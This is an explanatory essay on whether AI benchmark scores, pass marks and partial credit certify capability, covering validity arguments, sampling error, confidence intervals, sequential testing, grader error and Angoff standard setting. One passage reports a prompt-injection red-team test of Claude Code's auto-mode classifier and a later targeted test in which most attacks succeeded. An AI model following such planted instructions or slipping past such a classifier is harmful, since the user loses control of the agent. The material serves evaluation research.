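# Whether benchmark pass marks and partial-credit scores certify what an AI system can do

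## What it means for a test score to certify a skill

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a system on the tasks and publish its total score. Researchers use these scores to track progress, and companies and regulators use them to judge particular products. Many tests also have a pass mark, which is the lowest passing score. A score certifies a skill if it is strong enough evidence, for a stated decision, that the system has the skill at a stated level. Examiners have studied how to certify people's skills for a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

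Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to settle routine claims without a clerk checking the result. The insurer sets a pass mark of 80% and tests the system on 200 past claims. The system scores 85%. The insurer wants to know whether the system can do the job, but so far it knows only how a grader (the program, AI model or person that decides whether an answer earns credit) marked 200 answers.

### From the score to the decision

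Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, identified four inferences that link those two statements. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains them for teachers of medicine.

The scoring inference is the step from the credit an answer receives to the conclusion that the work is correct. It fails when the grader rewards an answer that a claims manager would send back, or rejects one she would accept. ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that shaped computer vision in the 2010s, counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a system could therefore earn full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by guessing the right breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

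Generalisation runs from the sample to all tasks of the same kind. Statisticians understand this step best. Write $f$ for the system and $(x_i, y_i)$ for claim $i$ and its correct settlement, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test yields the empirical error

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

which is 0.15 in the example. The insurer cares about the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over the whole population of such claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the empirical error stand in for the expected one: the test claims are independent of the system (so it did not train on them), they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. How many are enough depends partly on how close the score lies to the pass mark, which is where confidence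 intervals come in.

Even a perfect estimate of $R(f)$ describes only claims like those in the test, so applying it to real claims requires extrapolation. Archived claims have complete files, but a live claim may lack a receipt, or the customer may call and change the story. Cook and Hatala make the same observation about medical simulators, where hardly anyone wants to know how well a trainee performs on the simulator for its own sake.

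Even when a score certifies a skill, the insurer must still decide whether to let the system work alone. That decision depends on what the wrong settlements cost, whether they fall mostly on one group of customers, and how often clerks make mistakes now. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The measurement is sound, since its readings are reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Yet doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, because in many patients the biopsies and treatment that follow do more harm than good.

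*The interpretation-use argument* (2025) notes that Kane offered these four inferences as examples, and a particular use may need more or different ones. He also held that strong evidence for one part of the argument cannot make up for weakness in another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from benchmark scores, audits its own index inference by inference. Scoring failed because six of the nine linking benchmarks that could be tested behaved differently for models of different release years. The audit could not establish generalisation. Extrapolation passed because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and tracked two outside measures. This is respectable evidence that newer models are better, but it does not make up for the scoring failure, and it concerns the order of the models more than the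 level any of them has reached.

There is a further difficulty when different people supply the different pieces of evidence, as they usually do in AI. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences need not add up to a supported argument. In his notation,

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

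where $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that inference $C$ has enough support for its declared use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the argument that runs through $C_1$ and then $C_2$. One study might show that a bare language model answers written insurance questions well. Another might show that a product built on the model, with a clerk reviewing its output, settles claims well at one firm. Both can be sound, and the firm's result still owes nothing to the benchmark. The words "insurance claims" appear in both studies, which makes the join easy to assume. Reynolds's real case comes from law. Vendors advertised research tools as free of invented content on the strength of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found such content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

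### Four designs

Arguments about whether tests certify anything often go wrong because the parties have different kinds of test in mind.

| Design | What the tester does | What a good result shows directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled test | Draws some tasks from a much larger set and scores each | The system did well on these tasks |
| Partial credit | Gives points for the parts of a task done correctly, even if the whole task remains unfinished | The system got many parts right |
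| Pass mark | Compares the total with a fixed score | The total reached that score |
| Full-performance test | Has the candidate do the whole job and judges it by the standard the job itself uses | On this occasion the work met that standard |

When a benchmark combines sampling, partial credit and a pass mark, a system can pass without completing a single task correctly. Suppose each of the insurer's 200 claims has 20 requirements, such as applying the right policy, taking the right deduction and sending a letter to the right address. A system that meets 17 of the 20 on every claim scores 85% and passes, but it has not settled any claim correctly. Under full completion, where a task counts only if the system meets every requirement, the same work scores zero. A system that scored 85% under full completion would have settled 170 claims correctly and 30 incorrectly. The insurer would have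 good reason to treat the two systems differently, but both would pass with a pass mark of 80%.

A full-performance test avoids much of this trouble, since both the task and the standard come from the job. But whole jobs take time to do and to judge, so a tester can include only a few, and a few successes are weak evidence about the next hundred cases.

### What the score measures

The names of well-known benchmarks usually refer to constructs such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "safety" rather than to jobs. In testing, a construct is the skill or property that a test's makers want it to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that property rather than another.

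In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assess validity relative to the claim someone wants to make. They argue that it makes little sense to call a benchmark itself valid or invalid, because the same score can support a modest claim but not a grand one. They distinguish constructs, which can't be measured directly, from criteria, which can, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

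The main example used by Salaudeen and colleagues is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anyone who claims that a system answers such questions accurately must show that the test covers the relevant material (content validity) and that the result holds outside the test conditions (external validity). To claim that the system is good at scientific questions in general, one must also show that GPQA scores predict this wider performance (criterion validity). Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of this in the paper that introduced GPQA. Claiming that the system can reason requires construct validity as well. They also include consequential validity, which concerns what happens once people act on the result. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, reduces the procedure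 to asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match.

This helps the insurer somewhat, because "settles routine claims correctly" is a criterion that someone can check by giving the system real claims and counting how many it settles correctly. The insurer needs to know whether the test score predicts this count, not whether the system reasons. A test score can predict the count even if theorists disagree about what the test measures.

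Problems arise when people treat a benchmark's name as a substitute for that evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct skills, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. The researchers also tested whether assuming a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair predicted a model's individual answers better than assuming one shared ability. The gain in AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.011 for pairs that joined reasoning with knowledge and 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, tests with the same label differed at least as much as tests with different labels.

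Some benchmarks looked plainly mislabeled. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss this through prejudice or careless reading.

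The study acknowledges some limits. A single general ability could explain most of the capability scores, which would make the rankings agree whatever each test measured. The study also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so its results do not cover tests in which a system works through a long assignment. Still, the results are evidence against treating a pass on a "reasoning" benchmark as certifying reasoning in particular.

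### Compass and certificate

Most disputes over benchmarks concern two uses of the same score. In *Compass and certificate* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford calls a benchmark a compass when people use it to compare systems, and a certificate when they use it to justify trust in a system at some absolute level. (Koyejo also co-authored the papers by Salaudeen and by Desai, so these are not three independent sources.) Examiners of people have long made a similar distinction. A driving test has to show that the candidate can drive, regardless of how many others drive better.

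Defenders of benchmarks can point to a strong record. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet using the original procedure and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. Later researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks and that the scores themselves do not carry over even between similar datasets. An engineer choosing between two training methods needs only the ranking. Benchmarks have also been useful outside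 computing. The protein-structure models behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry demonstrated their accuracy in a benchmark contest that dates from 1994.

It is less clear how far this record extends to present-day language models. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI systems with examinations written for humans, accepts Hardt's case but argues that rankings stay stable only among models trained on the same data. Rival commercial models generally don't share training data. Koyejo also thinks each benchmark needs its own evidence that it works as a compass.

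People who deny that benchmarks show fitness for use can cite the same experiment. A fall of 11 to 14 points would take the insurer's system from 85% to between 71% and 74%, so it would fail even if it still outranked every competitor. The fall in the experiment occurred on new images gathered in the same way, with no cheating and no change to the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly find that the ImageNet evidence is good for inferences about rank but weak for inferences about absolute error.

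People who choose AI systems seem to give low benchmark scores more weight than high ones. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against doing so. They were comfortable comparing models by score, but in product and policy work they often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, including benchmarks their own organisations had built. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the asymmetry makes sense because a system that fails tidy test tasks will probably fail untidy real ones too, while a system that passes them may or may not handle the real ones.

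On the narrower question of certification, the sceptics have the stronger case, because the defenders' best evidence is about how systems rank, and a ranking alone doesn't show how capable any of them is. If one system has already proved itself in a job, and the test ranks systems in the same order as their performance in that job, then a system that ranks above the proven one is probably good enough too. Both conditions require evidence from outside the benchmark.

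Koyejo traces his distinction to Michael Scriven, who in 1967 separated two purposes of evaluating educational programmes. Formative evaluation takes place during development and helps the makers improve the programme. Summative evaluation comes at the end and judges whether the programme works. An instrument can be ready for one purpose but not the other. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a 2026 study of a checklist for setting up surgical robots, finds enough support for using the scores in training surgeons, but not yet for using them to accredit surgeons.

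Summative use calls for a stricter standard because its errors affect people who had no say in the test. A team that misreads a formative score wastes its own training run. In summative use, a false pass, meaning a candidate below the required level passes, exposes those people to an inadequate system, while a false fail withholds one that would have served them. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark does not fit the consequences of such errors. Koyejo considers regulators the worst placed. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first, but a regulator often has to rule on evidence available beforehand, from developers who have every reason to optimise against whatever threshold the regulator sets.

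No single study tests every step from a score to a decision. A statistician can estimate how much an 85% score might change with another 200 claims without knowing whether the grader marked any of them correctly. An audit of the grader doesn't show how the system performs on live claims, and a trial on live claims doesn't settle how much risk the insurer should accept. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and more evidence for one can't make up for missing evidence for another.

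## Sampling error at the pass mark

The insurer's system scored 85% on 200 past claims, and it would probably have scored slightly differently on another 200 from the same archive. Sampling error is the difference between a score on a sample of tasks and the success rate over all tasks of that kind. A short calculation gives its likely size, so a tester can plan for it.

### How often a weak system passes

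Call the system's true success rate $p$. An item scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so its average is $p$ and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

When items are independent, their variances add, so the number of right answers on $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ to get a proportion divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true rate:

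$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Now take a system with a true rate of 75% and a test with a pass mark of 80%. On 50 items the standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the mark is less than one standard error away. The system passes if it gets at least 40 answers right, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{j=40}^{50}\binom{50}{j}(0.75)^j(0.25)^{50-j} \approx 0.26.$$

A system that should fail will therefore pass about one time in four. On 500 items, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the system passes about once in 200 attempts.

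Good systems can also fail short tests. A system with a true rate of 85% scores below 80% on a 50-item test about 12% of the time. A system with a true rate of 79.9% passes roughly half the time on any test of ordinary length, but passing it does little harm because it is almost good enough.

All these figures assume a single attempt. If a system has probability $q$ of passing by luck, its chance of at least one pass in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. For the system with a true rate of 75%, the chances of a false pass are:

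| Items on the test | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 200 | 6% | 16% | 45% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |

Picking the best of several versions has the same effect. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, all with a true rate of 75%, and gives each its own 50-item test. The best score will be about 84% on average, and the developer may honestly believe that the version with that score is better than the rest. If the versions all take the same test, their sampling errors are partly correlated, so the inflation is smaller but still present. The simplest fix is to retest the chosen version on items that weren't used to choose it.

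### Pass, fail or undecided

In practice the insurer knows the score and has to reason back to the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Wilson's method, which works well for proportions, keeps every candidate rate $c$ that lies close enough to the observed score $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - c| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

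If the insurer's system had a true rate of 80%, the standard error on 200 claims would be 2.8 points. The observed 85% is 1.77 standard errors above 80%, so 80% stays in the interval, which runs from 79.4% to 89.3%. The system reached the pass mark, but the evidence does not exclude a true rate slightly below it. (A cruder formula, common in textbooks, computes the standard error from the observed score. It gives a lower end of 80.05%, just above the mark.)

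A tester can build this uncertainty into the decision by allowing three verdicts. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 AI models 142 questions about rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which vaccines the government funds for which patients. Before running any model, he decided how to judge the leading one. It would pass if its whole interval lay above the mark and fail if the whole interval lay below. If the interval crossed the mark, the result would be inconclusive and the test would need more questions.

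The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. If the pass mark were 95%, the result would be undecided because the interval includes the mark. The model would have needed at least 136 correct answers for the whole interval to be above the mark, which would count as a pass. If the answer key were wrong on two of the 127 questions marked correct, the whole interval would be below the mark and the model would fail.

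Epstein's original mark was 90%. He raised it to 95% in September 2026, after he knew the results of an earlier release, arguing that one error in ten is too many for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The change made a fail more likely, and a fail would have meant that his project continued. He discloses all this, and the change did not affect the verdict, which is undecided under either mark. If the interval had run from 91% to 94%, though, the change would have turned a pass into a fail.

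The number of items needed for a decision depends on how far the score lies from the mark. Rearranging Wilson's condition gives

$$n > \frac{1.96^2\,c(1-c)}{(\hat p-c)^2},$$

where $c$ is now the pass mark. The insurer would need about 246 claims if the score stayed at 85%, but more than 1,500 if it settled at 82%. For GPT-6 Astra Pro, Epstein estimates that about 350 questions would put the interval wholly below 95% if the score held. By the same formula, about 475 would put it wholly above 90%. He also points out that his rule judges the highest of 28 noisy scores and sets no maximum number of questions. Both features raise the chance of a wrong verdict.

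An interval only makes sense for a stated population of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, therefore calculates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions separately from accuracy on similar questions in general. If GPT-6 Astra Pro always gave the same answers, its accuracy on the 137 questions would be 92.7%, with no sampling error. The interval estimates its accuracy on other questions that Epstein might have written. He chose rules that are precise and easy to get wrong, and more than a third of his questions concern billing, so the interval doesn't apply to the questions that come up on a normal day in a clinic.

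Buyers who have already tested one version of a system often want to know only whether its replacement is as good. Developers, for instance, compress models by storing their numbers less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run, and then report that accuracy has barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims and found that none had stated in advance how large a difference would matter. A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small to find one. Singh therefore asks how many items it takes to show that the difference lies within a declared margin $m$. If both versions answer the same items, the noise comes only from those on which one is right and the other wrong. Where such items make up a share $d$ of the test, the requirement is

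$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 d.$$

The calculation allows a 5% risk of certifying two versions whose accuracy differs by as much as the margin, and gives an 80% chance of certifying them when they are equally accurate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, a compressed model and its original typically differ on 14% of items, with one right and the other wrong. Certifying that their scores are within two points of each other takes 2,164 items, and certifying that they are within one point takes four times as many.

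Comparing systems does not remove the need to measure how often they succeed. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that a record of which of two options did better can't reveal how well either did. Success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of wins and ties as rates of 20% and 10%. In their study of how AI agents recover from failed tasks, repeated runs of one model agreed on the best recovery method in 85% of comparisons, but the chosen method worked only 1.4% of the time. In the runs that agreed, every method had failed, so they all tied for best.

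Xu and colleagues also tried a rule that picks a best option only when the evidence is strong and otherwise abstains. With 128 runs per option, the rule nearly always identified the best option when it led by 40 points. When the lead was 6 points, the rule did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs.

### When a test finds no failures

For rare but serious errors, a tester may demand a perfect record. A system with success rate $r$ completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $r^n$. To claim a success rate of at least $r$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a system at exactly $r$ would have a perfect record no more than 5% of the time. Setting $r^n = 0.05$ gives

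$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(r)},$$

rounded up to a whole trial. So 59 flawless trials support a claim of 95% reliability, 299 support 99% and 2,995 support 99.9%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs 93, 473 and about 4,740 trials for the same three claims. A demand for perfection also turns away many good systems: one with a true reliability of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure.

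The formula counts independent trials, and rerunning the same item does not add one. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this distinction changes the result by a factor of ten. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for letting an AI model write and run software. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the model's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer approves each step. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or file. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode.

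If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If the scenarios are the independent units, $n$ is 72 and the bound is about 4%. Suppose that 2% of all scenarios of this kind always defeat the system and the rest never do. A sample of 72 scenarios would miss every dangerous one about 23% of the time, however many times each scenario was run. Treating the 720 runs as independent would put that chance at about one in two million.

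The true position usually lies somewhere between the two extremes. When a tester runs each of $n$ items $m$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much success rates differ between items and $\sigma_w^2$ how much results vary between runs of one item. More runs shrink only the part that contains $m$. In the earlier example, with 50 items and a true rate of 75%, ten runs of each item would cut the standard error from 6.1 points to 1.9 if every item were equally hard. If the system always got the same items right and the same ones wrong, the standard error would stay at 6.1.

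Evidence from small models suggests that results cluster strongly by item. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at various randomness settings. In his most detailed analysis, of Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of requests received the same verdict in all 20 runs. The model refused 83% of the time overall. If every run had independently had that same chance of refusal, only about 2.5% of requests would have been refused all 20 times. The other 32% of requests changed verdict at least once, so running each request once isn't enough either. An AI grader assigned the verdicts, and some of the changes may reflect its own inconsistency. All four models are also far smaller than the ones in Anthropic's test.

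No attacks succeeded in Anthropic's auto-mode test, so the result can't show how strongly outcomes clustered. The 4% bound is the safer one to quote because it holds however similar the runs of a scenario are. Anthropic also reports that its latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with neither the classifier nor permission prompts in place. The classifier therefore had very little to stop, so the perfect score is mainly evidence about the models.

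Either bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Sampled scenarios do not cover inputs that an adversary chooses to defeat the system, and Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that 60% to 80% of attempts succeeded in a later targeted test of auto mode.

This limit applies to statistical certification in general. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which a tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it and calculates an interval for the rate of acceptable answers. The guarantee covers that distribution, and Chaudhary and colleagues accept that a determined attacker will find isolated failures in so large a space of inputs. The method can still expose a bad system. It showed with high confidence that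 one vision-language model gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain.

### One success or an unbroken run

Repeated runs are useful for finding out how steadily a system handles a task. Developers summarise them in two ways with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If every task has the same success rate $p$ and tries are independent,

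$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

If a system has a $p = 0.75$ chance of succeeding on each of five independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 99.9%, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^5) is 24%. A score of 99.9% therefore means little until the reader knows which measure was used.

Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts matter little and successes can be identified, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The insurer can't use it, because the system sends each customer one settlement and nobody picks the best of five. Pass^k is closer to what the insurer needs if, say, the same type of claim arrives every day and must be settled correctly each time.

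Pass@k measures the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. An attack that works 0.4% of the time, the more favourable bound from the Claude Code test, has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

Averages over different tasks behave differently from the formulas. If a system always succeeds on three-quarters of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 75%. A wide gap between the two measures therefore points to erratic results on individual tasks, while a narrow gap points to tasks that the system either can or can't do. A tester who has run a task $n$ times with $c$ successes can estimate both without further runs:

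$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Seven successes in ten runs of a task give an estimated pass@3 of 99% and an estimated pass^3 of 29%. The tester then averages each figure over tasks, and the number of tasks still limits the precision of the average.

### Getting more from a limited budget

When the confidence interval includes the pass mark, the tester may be tempted to add items until it no longer does. Without a correction for repeated checks, this raises the error rate, because each check is another chance for the interval to exclude the mark by luck. For a system exactly at the mark, a single 95% interval excludes the mark 5% of the time. If the tester checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first exclusion, the error rate rises to about 14%.

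Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated looks at the results. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised one that suits pass marks. The tester names an unacceptable rate of correct answers, say 75%, and a good one, say 85%. After every answer, the tester updates a ratio of how probable the results so far would be at 85% to how probable they would be at 75%. A right answer multiplies the ratio by $0.85/0.75$, or about 1.13, and a wrong one multiplies it by $0.15/0.25$, or 0.6. The system passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to $1/19$. These limits keep the risk of a wrong verdict at either named rate to about 5%.

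A system that answers the first 24 items correctly passes immediately. If its true rate is 75% or 85%, the test takes 80 to 90 items on average, while a fixed-length test with the same risks needs about 170. Systems between the two rates take longer, around 135 items on average at 80% and sometimes many more. The calculation assumes that items are independent, the tester fixes both rates in advance and nobody changes the system during the test.

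Even a sequential test needs many items when failures are very rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider a system that succeeds 99.999% of the time. About 300,000 flawless trials would support a claim of that reliability. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million trials.

They save runs by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failure. Their experiments turned school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were far from evenly spread. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method begins by drawing inputs evenly, notes which values appear among the failures, and draws those values more often in the next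 round. After ten rounds it estimates the overall failure rate with a correction for the biased sampling:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_N f_N}{N}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs drawn, and $f_i$ is 1 if the system fails on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is $P_i/Q_i$, where $P_i$ is the probability of drawing input $i$ under even sampling and $Q_i$ is its probability under the new scheme. If the new scheme draws an input five times as often as even sampling would, a failure on it counts one-fifth as much.

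In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval. Most of the other gains were under 20-fold, and some were close to nothing. The best case also depended on asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each question 16 times and taking the majority answer, which removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. With four answers per question, the gain for the same model and template was almost nothing. The best-case failure rate therefore applies to a system that takes the majority of 16 answers, and a product that answers once would need its own estimate.

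Kim and colleagues say that the method may do no better than sampling evenly when failures are scattered. It also needs inputs that a template can describe and answers that a program can check. School arithmetic has both, but the insurer would first have to work out which features of a claim to vary.

When people check the answers, their time may limit the test more than the number of runs does. An AI grader is cheaper, but its mistakes don't average out over more runs. Suppose it flags 60% of wrong settlements (its true positive rate, TPR) and 2% of correct ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If a system gets 25% of claims wrong, the grader will flag about 16.5% of them all and give it a score of 83.5%. The system will pass at a mark of 80% although its true score is 75%, and a longer test makes this false pass more certain.

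Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by moving the mark. People label a small sample of answers, and the tester uses those labels to estimate the grader's error rates. If $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable failure rate, the equivalent rate of flagged answers is

$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

For the insurer, $\alpha$ is 20% and $\alpha'$ is 13.6%. The tester then lowers this limit further to allow for sampling error in the large set that the grader marked and in both estimates of the grader's accuracy. For a 5% risk of a false pass, the system passes only if the share of flagged answers is below

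$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}},$$

where $n_J$ is the number of answers marked by the grader, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the sample that people labelled.

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 claims and people label 200, of which 40 are wrong. The limit falls from 13.6% to 10.6%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 15%. Marking a million more claims by machine would barely change the limit, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. If the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, the limit would be about 13%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

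In this example the insurer would do slightly better to ignore the grader and test the system on the 200 human labels alone. A grader that caught 90% of wrong settlements and wrongly flagged 5% of correct ones would be worth using. Feng and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be before it improves on using human labels alone. They acknowledge that a rival method, prediction-powered inference, often detects good systems more reliably, but they prefer their own because it makes the grader's errors visible. Their correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the small sample and the large one. If a tester calibrates the grader on one system's answers and then uses it to mark another's, those rates may differ, because the new system may make mistakes that the grader is worse at catching.

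## Pass marks and performance tests in professional licensing

So far, the insurer's pass mark of 80% has just been a number someone chose. The sampling calculations show how likely a system is to reach it, but not whether 80% is good enough. Licensing bodies face the same problem with doctors, lawyers and accountants. Examiners have developed methods for choosing pass marks, a process they call standard setting.

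### How judges choose a pass mark

One widely used method of setting a pass mark is named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. For each test item, judges who know the work estimate what proportion of barely competent candidates, those who just deserve to pass, would answer correctly. Each judge's estimates add up to the score that judge expects from a barely competent candidate, and the average of these scores across judges is the pass mark. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* lists the British tests for doctors trained overseas and Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination as high-stakes exams that use the method.

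Suppose the insurer also examines its human clerks, and three claims managers judge a five-question test.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sum | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.15 |

If $p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s estimate for item $i$, with $n$ items and $J$ judges, the pass mark is

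$$c = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}.$$

Here $c$ is 3.15 out of 5, or 63%. If the insurer replaced question 5 with an easier one that the judges rated at 0.75, the pass mark would rise to 71%. An Angoff mark therefore applies only to the set of questions the judges rated, and a harder set gets a lower pass mark.

A fixed percentage pass mark doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the exam. Korea's medical licensing examination required 60% overall and at least 40% in each subject, a rule that Ahn and Ahn (2007), in *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, trace to the period of Japanese colonial rule and call arbitrary. About 95% of candidates passed in most of the years they examined, but only about 70% passed in 1995 and 1996, and about 85% in 2001 and 2003. Ahn and Ahn attribute the lower rates to harder exams. They don't rule out weaker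 candidates, but a country's medical graduates are unlikely to become so much worse for two years and then recover.

Ahn and Ahn recommend either of two replacements. One is a modified Angoff procedure with at least 10 judges and ideally 15 to 20. The judges first write down what a borderline candidate should know and be able to do. They then sit the examination, check their answers and make their first estimates in small groups. The organisers show them the resulting pass mark and its effect on candidates, so that they can spot an unrealistic one. The judges discuss and estimate twice more, concentrating in the last round on items where they still disagree.

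In the other replacement, the Bookmark method, judges receive the questions in order of measured difficulty instead of estimating a probability for each one. They place a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a set level, usually two-thirds. After several rounds, the median position becomes the pass mark. Ahn and Ahn prefer this method in theory but consider Angoff more practical for Korea, because the Bookmark method needs a statistical analysis of the questions beforehand. Neither method would require a change in the law. If the judges set the mark at 250 raw points, the board could convert the scores so that 250 became 60. A published pass mark of 60 would then no longer mean 60% of the answers were correct.

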